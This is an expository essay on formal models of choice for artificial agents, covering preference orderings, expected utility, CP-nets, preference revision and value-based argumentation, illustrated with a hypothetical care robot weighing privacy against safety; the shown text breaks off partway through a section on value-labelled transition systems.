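# Preference orderings and value filters in formal models of artificial agents' choice

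## How formal models describe an agent that chooses

A formal model of choice is a mathematical description of an agent choosing between several courses of action. The agent may be a person, a company or a machine. Economists use such models to predict what people will buy, philosophers use them to work out what rationality requires, and computer scientists build software on them. All of these models must represent what matters to the agent. Most do so with a preference ordering, which ranks the options, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one. In a smaller and more recent literature, the agent's values determine which statements about the world it accepts and reasons with, so some outcomes never enter its plans.

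### Propositions, states and options

A proposition is a statement that is true or false of a state of the world, such as "the door is open". A state is a set of propositions that can all be true together, so "the door is open" and "the door is shut" never belong to the same state. The model treats the propositions in the set as true and all others as false. An option is something the agent can choose, such as opening the door, and the menu is the set of options available to it at one moment.

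Options are easily confused with propositions because every option would make some propositions true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most philosophers take the items an agent compares to be propositions, while economists usually work with bundles of goods. An example in the entry supports the philosophers' view. Whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a shelter, so the goods matter for what she can bring about with them. On that view, an agent ranks options by the propositions they would make true.

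The simplest way to give a program an aim is to give it a goal. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preference*, defines a goal as a proposition that the agent wants to be true. An achievement goal has to hold in some final state ("Sam has coffee"), while a maintenance goal has to hold in every state along the way ("nobody is hurt"). A goal only sorts states into those that meet it and those that do not. A doctor who has to weigh suffering, life expectancy and cost against each other needs finer distinctions, and for such cases the textbook uses preferences.

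### Preference, utility and value

Sam, in the same textbook, prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea. Three drinks are enough for the definitions. Logicians usually start from weak preference, "at least as good as", and write A ≽ B. They then define the other two relations from it:

- strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not;
- indifference, A ∼ B: A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

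Sam's two preferences are strict. If Sam liked tea exactly as much as black coffee, each would be at least as good as the other, and Sam would be indifferent between them.

An ordering is transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. If Sam's ordering is transitive, it must also put cappuccino above tea. If Sam instead strictly prefers tea to cappuccino, the three preferences form a cycle. No drink is then at least as good as both of the others, so the rule "take the best" selects nothing from the full menu. Real tasters violate transitivity in a milder way. The *Preferences* entry describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them but may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Many theorists still require an ideally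 rational agent to have transitive preferences.

Completeness is a separate requirement that, for every pair of options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Suppose Sam ranks cappuccino first but has no view on how black coffee compares with tea. The gap does not matter when all three are available, because Sam takes the cappuccino. If the milk runs out, only black coffee and tea are left, and the ordering gives no guidance. Sam is not indifferent between them, since indifference would mean judging each at least as good as the other, and Sam has made neither judgment. Some gaps close once the agent learns more or thinks harder. Others may never close, because the options differ in ways that the agent has no common basis for comparing. The entry's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

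A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a higher number means more preferred. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent Sam's original ordering, and so can 500, 2 and 1, because only their order matters. Every complete and transitive ordering of a finite menu has such a function. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure that quantity accurately and that economists should confine themselves to comparisons. From then on, preference was the basic notion and utility was a numerical representation of it. Some models also need the sizes of the gaps between numbers. For example, Sam may accept a messier kitchen if the coffee is exceptionally good, and a model of that trade-off must include how much better the coffee is. Preferences of this kind are called cardinal, and those that consist only of an order are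 called ordinal.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have preferences. Mentalists treat preferences as states of mind and deny that machines have them, though they allow that a machine's behaviour may fit an ordering. Functionalists identify a preference by the part it plays in producing behaviour, so a program could have preferences. A designer can mostly ignore this dispute, but "the robot prefers A to B" remains ambiguous. It may mean that the program uses an ordering that ranks A above B, or only that some ordering would reproduce the robot's choices, which can be true even if the program contains no ordering.

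Here a "value" is a general consideration that an agent cares about, such as privacy or safety, rather than a number, as it often is in mathematics. Values can be reasons for preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) takes from the logician Georg Henrik von Wright a distinction between intrinsic preferences, which express taste alone, and extrinsic preferences, which rest on reasons. Sam's preference for cappuccino is intrinsic. A clinic has an extrinsic preference if it prefers one records system to another because the first keeps patients' files private. A model of the clinic's preference needs one layer for the reasons and another for the ordering they support.

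Values need not work through an ordering, however. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) attach values directly to propositions and use two separate assessments. The agent's value profile records how important each value is to the agent in general, while a second function gives the agent's rating of a particular proposition by a particular value. For example, someone can care a great deal about taste and still rate a particular drink poorly on it. Both assessments use the same finite scale, plus a mark for "not relevant", because many propositions have no bearing on a given value.

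### Two architectures for acting on propositions

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning in the 1980s, and *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) described how to build working systems on the idea. Beliefs hold the agent's information about its surroundings, desires hold its objectives, which may conflict, and intentions hold the courses of action it has committed to. The practical reason for storing intentions separately is that a designer can then control how often the agent reconsiders them. An air-traffic system that recomputed the whole landing sequence every time the wind shifted would lose time it needs for acting, while one that never reconsidered would follow plans that had stopped working. Rao and Georgeff's interpreter runs in a loop. An option generator reads a queue of events and returns a list of options,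 and a deliberator picks some of them and adds them to the intentions. The agent then executes whatever step is due, takes in new events, and drops the aims it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, is a planner designed to search for a sequence of operators, or planning actions, that turns an initial model of the world into one in which the goal is provably true (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971, *STRIPS*). In the simplified version that Wyner and colleagues use, an operator consists of four sets of propositions: preconditions that must be true, preconditions that must be false, additions (what the action makes true) and deletions (what it makes false). The operator for opening a door might require that "the door is shut" is true and "the door is locked" is false, add "the door is open" and delete "the door is shut". Whatever an operator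 does not add or delete stays as it was, so a lamp that was on is still on after the door opens. This assumption, called inertia, means that the designer does not have to list everything an action leaves unchanged, but also that unwanted facts persist from state to state until an operator deletes them.

### What the architectures leave open

Both designs explain how an agent reasons with propositions once it has them, but not how it comes to have those propositions rather than others. The dispute between orderings and filters begins with this second question. The BDI model, as Wyner and colleagues put it, "leaves open by what means an agent selects the propositions to reason about". The same gap is plainer in a STRIPS planner, whose conditions, operators, initial state and goal are all inputs.

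The BDI literature supports the complaint. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, by De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes a BDI program as a set of initial beliefs, in some cases a set of goals, and a library of rules that match plans to events. It also summarises Bratman's picture of practical reasoning, in which the agent weighs considerations in light of what it believes, desires, values and cares about. The program has components for beliefs and desires but none for values. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) groups goals, preferences and values together as desires. In the robot model of *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), the tasks are fixed and every desire becomes a goal at once, so the robot has nothing to select.

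The programmer usually selects the options an agent considers. Rao and Georgeff give a clear example in OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. An aircraft can meet its arrival time in many ways, for instance by flying low at full speed, but the plans of the aircraft agents included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. A judgement about what matters had therefore limited the options before any agent deliberated. The logical constraints in Rao and Georgeff's theory do not supply such a judgement. One requires that an agent that desires to achieve a proposition also believes that proposition to be an option. This rules out some incoherent combinations of belief and desire but does not determine what the agent should desire.

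These agents do some of the selecting themselves. The deliberator selects among options, and the designs in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) include "adoption filters", which decide when a candidate goal becomes an intention. But the examples given there are feasibility checks and human approval, and the goals come from users, alerts or policies. This is probably right for an airport, where the authorities can settle in advance what counts as a good landing sequence. It is harder to settle such things in advance for a machine in someone's home. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) consider home assistants that must decide whether to disclose sensitive information, where the people affected may disagree about which considerations count at all. They build the agents' values into the step that determines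 which reasons are relevant.

### A care robot and a missed dose

A hypothetical care robot finds that a patient has missed a dose of medicine. It can remind the patient aloud, phone the family with the medical details, or record the dose as declined and close the case. Each option would make a different proposition true, and the robot rates each proposition by two values, privacy and safety, with higher ratings being better. The ratings are assumed for this example.

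| Option | Proposition it makes true | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient aloud | The patient has heard a spoken reminder | 2 | 2 |
| Phone the family with medical details | The family knows the medical details | 1 | 4 |
| Record the dose as declined and close the case | The record shows a declined dose and the case is closed | 4 | 1 |

The two columns rank the options in exactly opposite orders, so no option is at least as good as another on both values. The table rates the propositions by privacy and safety but does not include a value profile, which would show how important each value is to the robot.

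A planner could act on this case without the ratings. Each option becomes an operator that has "the patient has missed a dose" as its precondition and adds the proposition in the second column. If the designer writes "the case is closed" as the goal, the planner records the dose as declined. If the designer writes "a relative knows about the missed dose", it phones the family. The planning is sound both times, and the designer's choice of goal alone determines the action. By inertia, "the patient has missed a dose" stays true in either plan, because no operator deletes it.

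If the robot is to choose an action by its own values, the model needs a rule for getting from the ratings to an action, and the available representations differ on what the robot should do. In one, the robot ranks the three options by some rule that weighs privacy against safety, then takes the best. In the other, the robot's values determine which of the three propositions it admits at all, and it plans with only those.

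## The case for comparing options

Suppose the care robot has three options, and its designer decides which one it would take from each of the three possible pairs. Unless these choices form a cycle, they give an ordering, and the robot can take the top option from any menu. The designer doesn't need to mention motives, feelings or a theory of value. The ordering view is attractive mainly because an agent needs some way to choose between two options, and an ordering contains little else. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations (the study of what agents are and how they work), describes a preference ordering as arguably "the weakest representation of values".

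An ordering also leaves open what the agent cares about. Preferences need not be selfish, although the buyers in many economic models are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the examples of someone who prefers giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners and someone who would rather die than let his child die. The economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that each person has several rankings, including one for narrow self-interest and one for commitments that may go against it. The philosopher John Broome interprets the rankings as describing what is objectively better, regardless of what anyone wants. The same formalism fits all of these cases and would also fit a robot that cared only about privacy.

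The usual defence of the condition about circles is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she prefers. She starts with A, and a dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She has A again but has lost 30 cents, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she will always pay for a preferred swap, whatever she has paid before. A collector who stopped trading once she noticed the pattern could keep her cyclic preferences without losing more money, so the money pump gives designers a strong reason to avoid such preferences but does not prove that they must.

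### Lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

An ordering of outcomes is enough to choose an action when the agent knows what each action will bring about, but not under risk. Suppose a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She likes being dry without an umbrella best, being dry with one second, and being wet least. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If her utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so she should leave it. Her ranking of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so the best action also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

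John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to work out how much better one option is than another from comparisons alone. Their method uses lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If she had been willing to swap Bangkok for a lottery with only a slim chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been barely higher than Amsterdam's.

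The theorem states when this works for all of an agent's preferences at once. It has four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, including lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes. The other two apply to any lotteries A, B and C:

- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
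- Independence: if A ≽ B, then mixing both with the same C, in the same proportions, leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second.

For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility, Σ pᵢu(oᵢ). The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that works has the form a·u + b, where a > 0. For example, the traveller's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5.

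These utilities, too, only summarise the agent's preferences, so the theorem does not imply that the robot looks up utilities and then forms its preferences. To conclude that an agent really has a utility function, we must also assume that whoever can be represented as maximising expected utility really does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject it because other representations fit the same preferences, including some in which the agent fails to maximise expected utility and has beliefs that break the laws of probability. The utilities also have no common unit across agents, so if the robot and the patient each assign 0.75 to an outcome, it does not necessarily matter equally to both.

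The theorem also doesn't prove that a rational agent must obey the axioms. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Continuity looks wrong to people who say that no chance of winning $10 would be worth any risk of death, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample, which is to independence. One ticket out of 100 is drawn, and the prizes are as follows.

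| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is certain, and prefer L3 to L4, because they may win nothing either way. The last column is the same for both lotteries in each pair, so by independence it should make no difference to the choice. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. The first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), while the second requires the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

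### Three orderings for the care robot

The theorem assumes that the agent already has preferences. The care robot has only ratings: 2 for privacy and 2 for safety if it reminds the patient; 1 and 4 if it phones the family; and 4 and 1 if it closes the case. A designer has to turn these ratings into an ordering, and there are three common ways to do it.

Dominance uses the fewest assumptions. One option is at least as good as another if it rates at least as high on every value, and strictly better if it also rates higher on at least one. Dominance leaves all three of the robot's options unranked because their privacy and safety ratings are opposed, but it can still rule out an option in other cases. If the robot could also hand the patient a written note, rated 3 for privacy and 2 for safety, the note would beat the spoken reminder without anyone having to weigh privacy against safety.

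If a designer treated every such conflict as a tie, indifference would not be transitive. The phone call would tie with both the spoken reminder and the note, even though the note was strictly better than the reminder. Leaving the pairs unranked avoids the contradiction but gives the robot no instruction.

A priority ordering, which theorists call lexical or lexicographic, ranks options by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. Putting safety first gives phone ≻ remind ≻ close, so the robot phones the family, while putting privacy first reverses the order, so the robot closes the case. Neither value produces any ties, so the second value has no influence in either case.

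Under risk, a priority ordering conflicts with continuity, as the robot example shows. Suppose the robot ranks lotteries by expected safety first and expected privacy second, and must choose between the reminder and a lottery that yields the phone call with probability p and the closed case otherwise. The reminder's safety is 2 and the lottery's expected safety is 1 + 3p, so the robot prefers the lottery if p is above 1/3 and the reminder if p is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3 safety is tied, and the lottery wins on privacy by 3 to 2. The robot is not indifferent at any p, so no utility function can represent its preferences as maximising expected utility. This is a problem in practice because any gain in expected safety, however small, overrides any loss of privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same difficulty for an absolute ban on killing the innocent, since very many acts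 carry some small chance of killing an innocent person.

A weighted sum multiplies each rating by the importance of its value and adds the results. If every weight is 1, phoning and closing the case tie at 5, and the reminder comes last at 4. More weight on safety breaks the tie in favour of phoning, and more weight on privacy in favour of closing the case.

| Rule | Resulting order | The robot's action |
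|---|---|---|
| Dominance | No pair ranked | None determined |
| Safety first | Phone ≻ remind ≻ close | Phone the family |
| Privacy first | Close ≻ remind ≻ phone | Close the case |
| Sum, equal weights | Phone ∼ close ≻ remind | Either of the tied options |

A designer who thinks the reminder is the sensible compromise cannot make it win by adjusting the weights. If safety has weight w and privacy has weight 1 − w, the reminder always scores 2, the phone call scores 1 + 3w and the closed case scores 4 − 3w. For the reminder to score at least as high as both, w would have to be at most 1/3 and also at least 2/3, which is impossible. This problem is specific to weighted sums, and the designer could use a different ordering. For instance, ranking options by their lowest rating puts the reminder first, because its lowest rating is 2 and each of the others has a rating of 1.

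Sums also need more information from the ratings than the other two rules do. If the safety ratings record only an order, the designer may replace 1, 2 and 4 with 1, 2 and 3. Dominance and priority give the same results as before, but the equal-weight sum no longer gives a tie, because closing the case scores 5 and the other two options score 4. The sum is meaningful only if one step of safety is worth a fixed amount of privacy, and people often disagree about the amount. A rule that ranked every option without such an exchange rate would be convenient, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause (1986) proved that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet four plausible-looking conditions and always yield a complete and transitive ordering.

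### Storing an ordering too large to list

An agent can easily list three options, but each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible outcomes, so 20 features give 1,048,576. The essay *practical reasoning* describes a diner whose moderate menu and wine list allow more than 400,000 combinations of food and drink, and nobody compares them all one by one. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a compact way to store preferences over so many outcomes, called a conditional preference network, or CP-net.

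A CP-net consists of preferences that hold "all else being equal". Someone who says that a round table is better than a square one usually means that round beats square among tables of similar height, wood and price. He may still take a cheap square table over an expensive round one. To build the network, the designer asks, for each feature, which other features affect the person's preference about it. These are its parents, and the designer draws an arrow from each parent to the feature. A small table then gives the preference for every combination of the parents' settings. One of Boutilier and colleagues' examples is a dinner with three features:

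| Feature | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | None | Meat ≻ fish |
| Soup | Main course | With meat: fish soup ≻ vegetable soup. With fish: vegetable soup ≻ fish soup |
| Wine | Soup | With fish soup: white ≻ red. With vegetable soup: red ≻ white |

Five preferences cover eight possible dinners, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of features. If the preference about each of 20 yes-or-no features depends on at most two other features, 80 preferences are enough to cover about a million outcomes.

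To find the best dinner, a program works down from the top, giving each feature the preferred setting given its parents' settings. It picks meat, then fish soup, then white wine. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the program sets the main course to fish, then picks vegetable soup and red wine. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of features.

Comparing two arbitrary dinners is harder. The program looks for a chain of dinners in which each step changes one feature for the worse. Suppose the first dinner is meat, fish soup and red wine. Changing the soup to vegetable makes the dinner worse. Then changing the wine to white makes it worse again, because red goes better with vegetable soup. The first dinner is therefore better than meat, vegetable soup and white wine. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in a network whose arrows never form a loop, such a chain exists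 exactly when one outcome beats the other in every ordering that fits the tables. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), finding the chain is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method is fast in all cases.

Some pairs of dinners have no chain in either direction. A dinner of fish, vegetable soup and red wine violates only the preference about the main course. A dinner of meat, vegetable soup and white wine violates the preferences about soup and wine. The tables do not determine whether two lesser violations outweigh a greater one, so two complete orderings fit them equally well. A CP-net without loops always has at least one ordering that fits it, while a network with loops may have none.

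As a side effect, the arrows make some preferences more important than others. Other things being equal, going against the preference for a parent is always worse than going against the preference for its child. Because the diner's choice of wine depends on the soup, her preference about soup takes priority, even though nobody asked her which matters more. Similarly, if the care robot's designer lets the amount of medical detail depend on whom the robot tells, the choice of listener takes priority over the amount of detail, whether or not the designer intended that.

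Programmers have used CP-nets in working software. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that stores a physician's preferences about how to display a medical record. In their example, the program hides the CT image by default and shows the X-ray divided into segments. When a reader zooms in on part of the CT image, the program recomputes the best display that respects this choice, and now shows a plain X-ray and summarised notes. The conditional form also suits norms. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applies it to duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty, such as the duty to apologise for a broken promise.

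### Verdicts without reasons

An ordering can record that the robot would rather phone the family than close the case, but not why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to expected utility theory, which lacks the means to describe the reasons for an agent's preferences. The omission matters when the robot meets a new case, because two robots that ranked the original options identically may then choose differently. For example, one robot might put safety first while another uses a sum with weight 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on privacy. The second robot scores the phone call 3.1, the reminder 2 and the closed case 1.9, so both robots rank the three options in the same order. If the missed dose is only a vitamin, closing the case rates 3 for safety instead of 1, and the reminder also rates 3. The safety-first robot still phones the family, but the other scores the phone call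 3.1 and the closed case 3.3, so it closes the case.

Defenders of orderings can reasonably reply that the short descriptions are at fault, since "phone the family" leaves out everything that made the call attractive. If the designer describes each option with its ratings, as in "phone the family, privacy 1, safety 4", and orders all options of that form, the two robots have different orderings from the start. Decision theorists defend expected utility against Allais in the same way. Someone who draws ticket 1 in L1 gets nothing after turning down a certain $2,400, and may regret it. If "$0 with regret" is a different outcome from "$0", then L1 and L3 are no longer the same lottery once the last column is removed, and the popular preferences satisfy independence.

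This reply can be taken too far. A robot that phones the family on Monday and closes an identical case on Tuesday looks inconsistent, but a defender could describe Tuesday's option as "closing the case the day after a phone call". If options can be described this freely, any record of choices fits some ordering, and the axioms rule nothing out. Some theorists accept this and treat expected utility as a way to organise what we say about an agent's beliefs and desires. Others limit the descriptions, either by counting only differences that a reasonable agent could care about or by weighing fit against simplicity. Limiting the descriptions is more useful for a machine, because its designer can fix the list of relevant features before anyone observes its choices. A tester can then find that no ordering over those features fits the choices.

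However, deciding what goes on the list is itself a judgement about what matters, and the ordering does not provide it. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List make that judgement part of the model by deriving preferences from the properties an agent attends to. Wyner and colleagues use the agent's value profile to select propositions before any comparison.

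## Ethical choice by ranking preferences, principles and values

A designer can bring ethical reasons into a preference ordering by pairing it with a second ranking. Economists had this idea before anyone used it in software. In 1955 John Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, or what she actually wants, from her ethical preferences, or what she would want if she considered everyone's interests impartially. She can find her ethical preferences by imagining that she has an equal chance of being each person affected. A landlord with ten tenants may subjectively prefer to raise the rent, but he would probably prefer a lower rent if he had ten chances in eleven of being a tenant.

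In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished two ways people depart from self-interest. Someone acts from sympathy if she helps another person because that person's suffering makes her feel worse. She acts from commitment if she helps because she thinks the suffering is wrong, even when helping leaves her worse off. Economists used a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual choices. Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

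Sen's alternative includes metarankings, which rank whole orderings instead of options. A smoker who wishes she did not enjoy cigarettes ranks an ordering she does not have above her own. The care robot's designer could express a moral view about how the robot should weigh its values by ranking the safety-first ordering above the equal-weight sum, and the sum above the privacy-first ordering. The robot would still need a method for changing its ordering when a moral rule contradicts only part of it.

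### Revising an ordering to obey a moral rule

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, give a method for revising an agent's preferences when it must accept a new one, such as a moral rule or a user's instruction. The agent starts with a ranking that has no ties and should keep as much of it as it can. The method applies to preferences the approach of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM), who in 1985 described how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them.

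Suppose the agent ranks 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, and the new preference puts 3 over 1. Adding the new preference to the old ranking would create a cycle, so the agent must give up 1 over 2 or 2 over 3. Haret and Wallner treat these direct comparisons, which hold between neighbours in the ranking, as the agent's explicit preferences, and 1 over 3 as only a consequence of them. The agent decides which to give up by using a second ranking, of the direct comparisons, an idea Haret and Wallner credit to Sen.

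The procedure has three steps:

1. Accept the new preference in full.
2. Add every comparison that is not part of a cycle with it.
3. Go through the remaining direct comparisons from the dearest to the least dear. At each level, add all the comparisons on that level if they create no cycle, and otherwise add none of them.

In Haret and Wallner's main example, the initial ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the new preference puts 3 over 1. Of the direct comparisons in the initial ranking, the agent most wants to keep 1 over 2, and it gives equal priority to 2 over 3 and 3 over 4. It first accepts 3 over 1. Item 4 is not part of the conflict, so it stays below the other three. The agent then adds 1 over 2, which creates no cycle. It cannot add 2 over 3, because 3 is now above 1 and 1 is above 2. The result is 3, 1, 2, 4, which also reverses the order of 2 and 3, although the new preference did not mention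 2.

The same thing can happen to the care robot. Suppose it starts with the privacy-first ordering, close ≻ remind ≻ phone, and the clinic adds a rule that phoning the family is better than closing the case. The robot's action then depends on which of its old comparisons has higher priority.

| Dearer comparison | Revised ordering | The robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| Close over remind | Phone ≻ close ≻ remind | Phone the family |
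| Remind over phone | Remind ≻ phone ≻ close | Remind the patient |
| Neither | Phone ≻ close, with the reminder unranked | Phone or remind, undetermined |

In all three cases the robot obeys the clinic's rule. But if the clinic wrote the rule to make the robot phone the family, it gets what it wanted only in the first row. Haret and Wallner offer two ready-made rankings of comparisons, mainly to show that the method works, and neither has any moral basis. One treats all the comparisons as equally important and leads to the last row. The other favours comparisons nearer the top of the old ordering and leads to the phone call.

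### What makes a revision coherent

Haret and Wallner want an agent's choices to be coherent, but they do not try to determine which comparisons it should value. They state four postulates for coherent choice. In the last two, A and B are pieces of new information that are compatible with each other.

- P1: the agent builds the result only from the new information, its old direct comparisons and whatever follows from these by transitivity.
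- P2: the agent keeps every comparison that is not in a cycle with the new information.
- P3: revising by A and B together yields only comparisons that also follow from revising by A and then simply adding B.
- P4: if adding B in that way creates no cycle, revising by A and B together yields all of those comparisons.

P1 prevents the agent from adding unsupported preferences. In the three-item example, an agent without P1 could accept 3 over 1, drop both of its old direct comparisons, and put 3 over 2. The result has no cycle and contains the new preference, but nobody stated 3 over 2, and it doesn't follow from anything the agent kept. P3 and P4 are meant to keep the agent's priorities stable across revisions. If it once gives up 2 over 3 to keep 1 over 2, it should not do the opposite when a later instruction leaves it with the same choice.

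The representation theorem shows that applying the procedure to any ranking of the direct comparisons produces revisions that satisfy all four postulates, and that any agent whose revisions satisfy them behaves as if it were following such a ranking. The theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's in that an observer can recover a hidden ranking from behaviour. For example, suppose an agent has the preference order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the observer wants to know which comparison it ranks higher, 1 over 2 or 3 over 4. The observer tells it that 2 beats 3 and 4 beats 1. Keeping both of the original comparisons would now create a cycle, so the agent drops the one it ranks lower.

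The theorem holds only if A and B are "coordinated", which roughly means that B does not prevent the agent from keeping a group of old comparisons that it could have kept under A alone. Suppose the initial ranking is again 1, 2, 3, 4, and the agent cares most about keeping 1 over 2, then 2 over 3, then 3 over 4. If A puts 4 over 1, the agent drops 3 over 4 and arrives at 4, 1, 2, 3. If B also puts 3 over 1, the agent can no longer keep both 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, so it drops 2 over 3. It can then keep 3 over 4, and the result is 3, 4, 1, 2. An instruction about a different pair of items has restored the comparison the agent cared about least, which violates P3. Haret and Wallner see nothing wrong with such instructions and conclude that P3 and P4 should not apply to them.

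But their definition of coordination seems too permissive, because it disregards old comparisons that A or B directly confirms or reverses. Suppose B puts 2 over 1 instead. A and B are now coordinated by the definition. The agent must drop 1 over 2, but it keeps the other two comparisons and arrives at the order 2, 3, 4, 1. This again restores 3 over 4, so P3 fails. A definition that also considered reversed comparisons would exclude this case. The procedure still gives an answer, but a designer should not rely on the theorem to guarantee stable priorities when one instruction follows another.

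### Arguments that promote values

Two people may both accept that equality matters and that enterprise deserves reward, yet disagree about raising income tax because they rank these values differently. Neither will give way just because the other has a sound argument. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) presents a formal model of such disputes. It builds on the work of Phan Minh Dung, who represented a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. Bench-Capon gives each argument a value that it promotes or defends, and gives each audience a ranking of the values. An argument defeats one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher, in which case the audience can accept both.

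He applies the model to a well-known puzzle about property. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The case involves six arguments and two values.

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A person may use another's property to save his life | Life | d, f |
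| b | Hal must compensate Carla by replacing the insulin | Property | a, e |
| c | Hal may take it even if he is too poor to replace it | Life | b |
| d | Poverty is no defence against a charge of theft | Property | c |
| e | Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | a |
| f | Nobody may save his own life by endangering another's | Life | c |

For an audience that ranks life over property, b's attacks on a and e fail because b rests on the lower value. Nothing else attacks e, so the audience accepts e, and e defeats a. Nothing else attacks d or f, so the audience accepts both. Then f defeats c, the only argument attacking b, so the audience accepts b as well as d, e and f.

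An audience that ranks property over life accepts b, because c's attack on b fails. Argument b then defeats a and e. With a defeated, the audience also accepts d and f, which together defeat c.

Both audiences therefore accept b, d and f, and both reject a and c. Even people who put life first must conclude that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if audiences accept it under every ranking of the values. The simplest case is a cycle of three arguments, two based on safety and one on privacy. The privacy argument attacks one safety argument, which attacks the other, which attacks the privacy argument. If privacy ranks higher, the attack on the privacy argument fails. If safety ranks higher, the privacy argument's attack fails, so its target survives and defeats the other safety argument. The audience accepts the privacy argument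 either way.

This is the best available reply to the complaint that a model based on rankings merely returns what its designer put in. But the result depends on which arguments have been made. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, e no longer applies. An audience that puts life first then accepts a and c, and one that puts property first accepts b, d and f, so no argument is accepted by both. If someone adds that another diabetic may depend on Carla's stock, and that Hal cannot know how much she has, both audiences accept b, d and f again. Bench-Capon gives rules for finding which argument a debater should add to change the outcome. "Objectively acceptable" therefore means acceptable under every ranking given the current arguments, and a new argument can remove that status.

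### Actions that promote or demote values

Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon later attached values to actions in a transition system, a diagram of states connected by arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. In their version, the action-based alternating transition system with values (AATS+V), each arrow represents what all the agents do together and is labelled with the values this promotes, demotes or leaves unchanged. Each label can then serve as a reason for or against an action.

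In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) apply a similar system, with one agent, to whole plans. Their robot, whose values are privacy, safety and staying in good condition, has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy and can take one of three routes.

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Short cut through the neighbour's garden | Nothing | Privacy |
| Normal path, then across the road away from the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
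| Normal path, then the crosswalk, then through water | Privacy, safety | Good condition |

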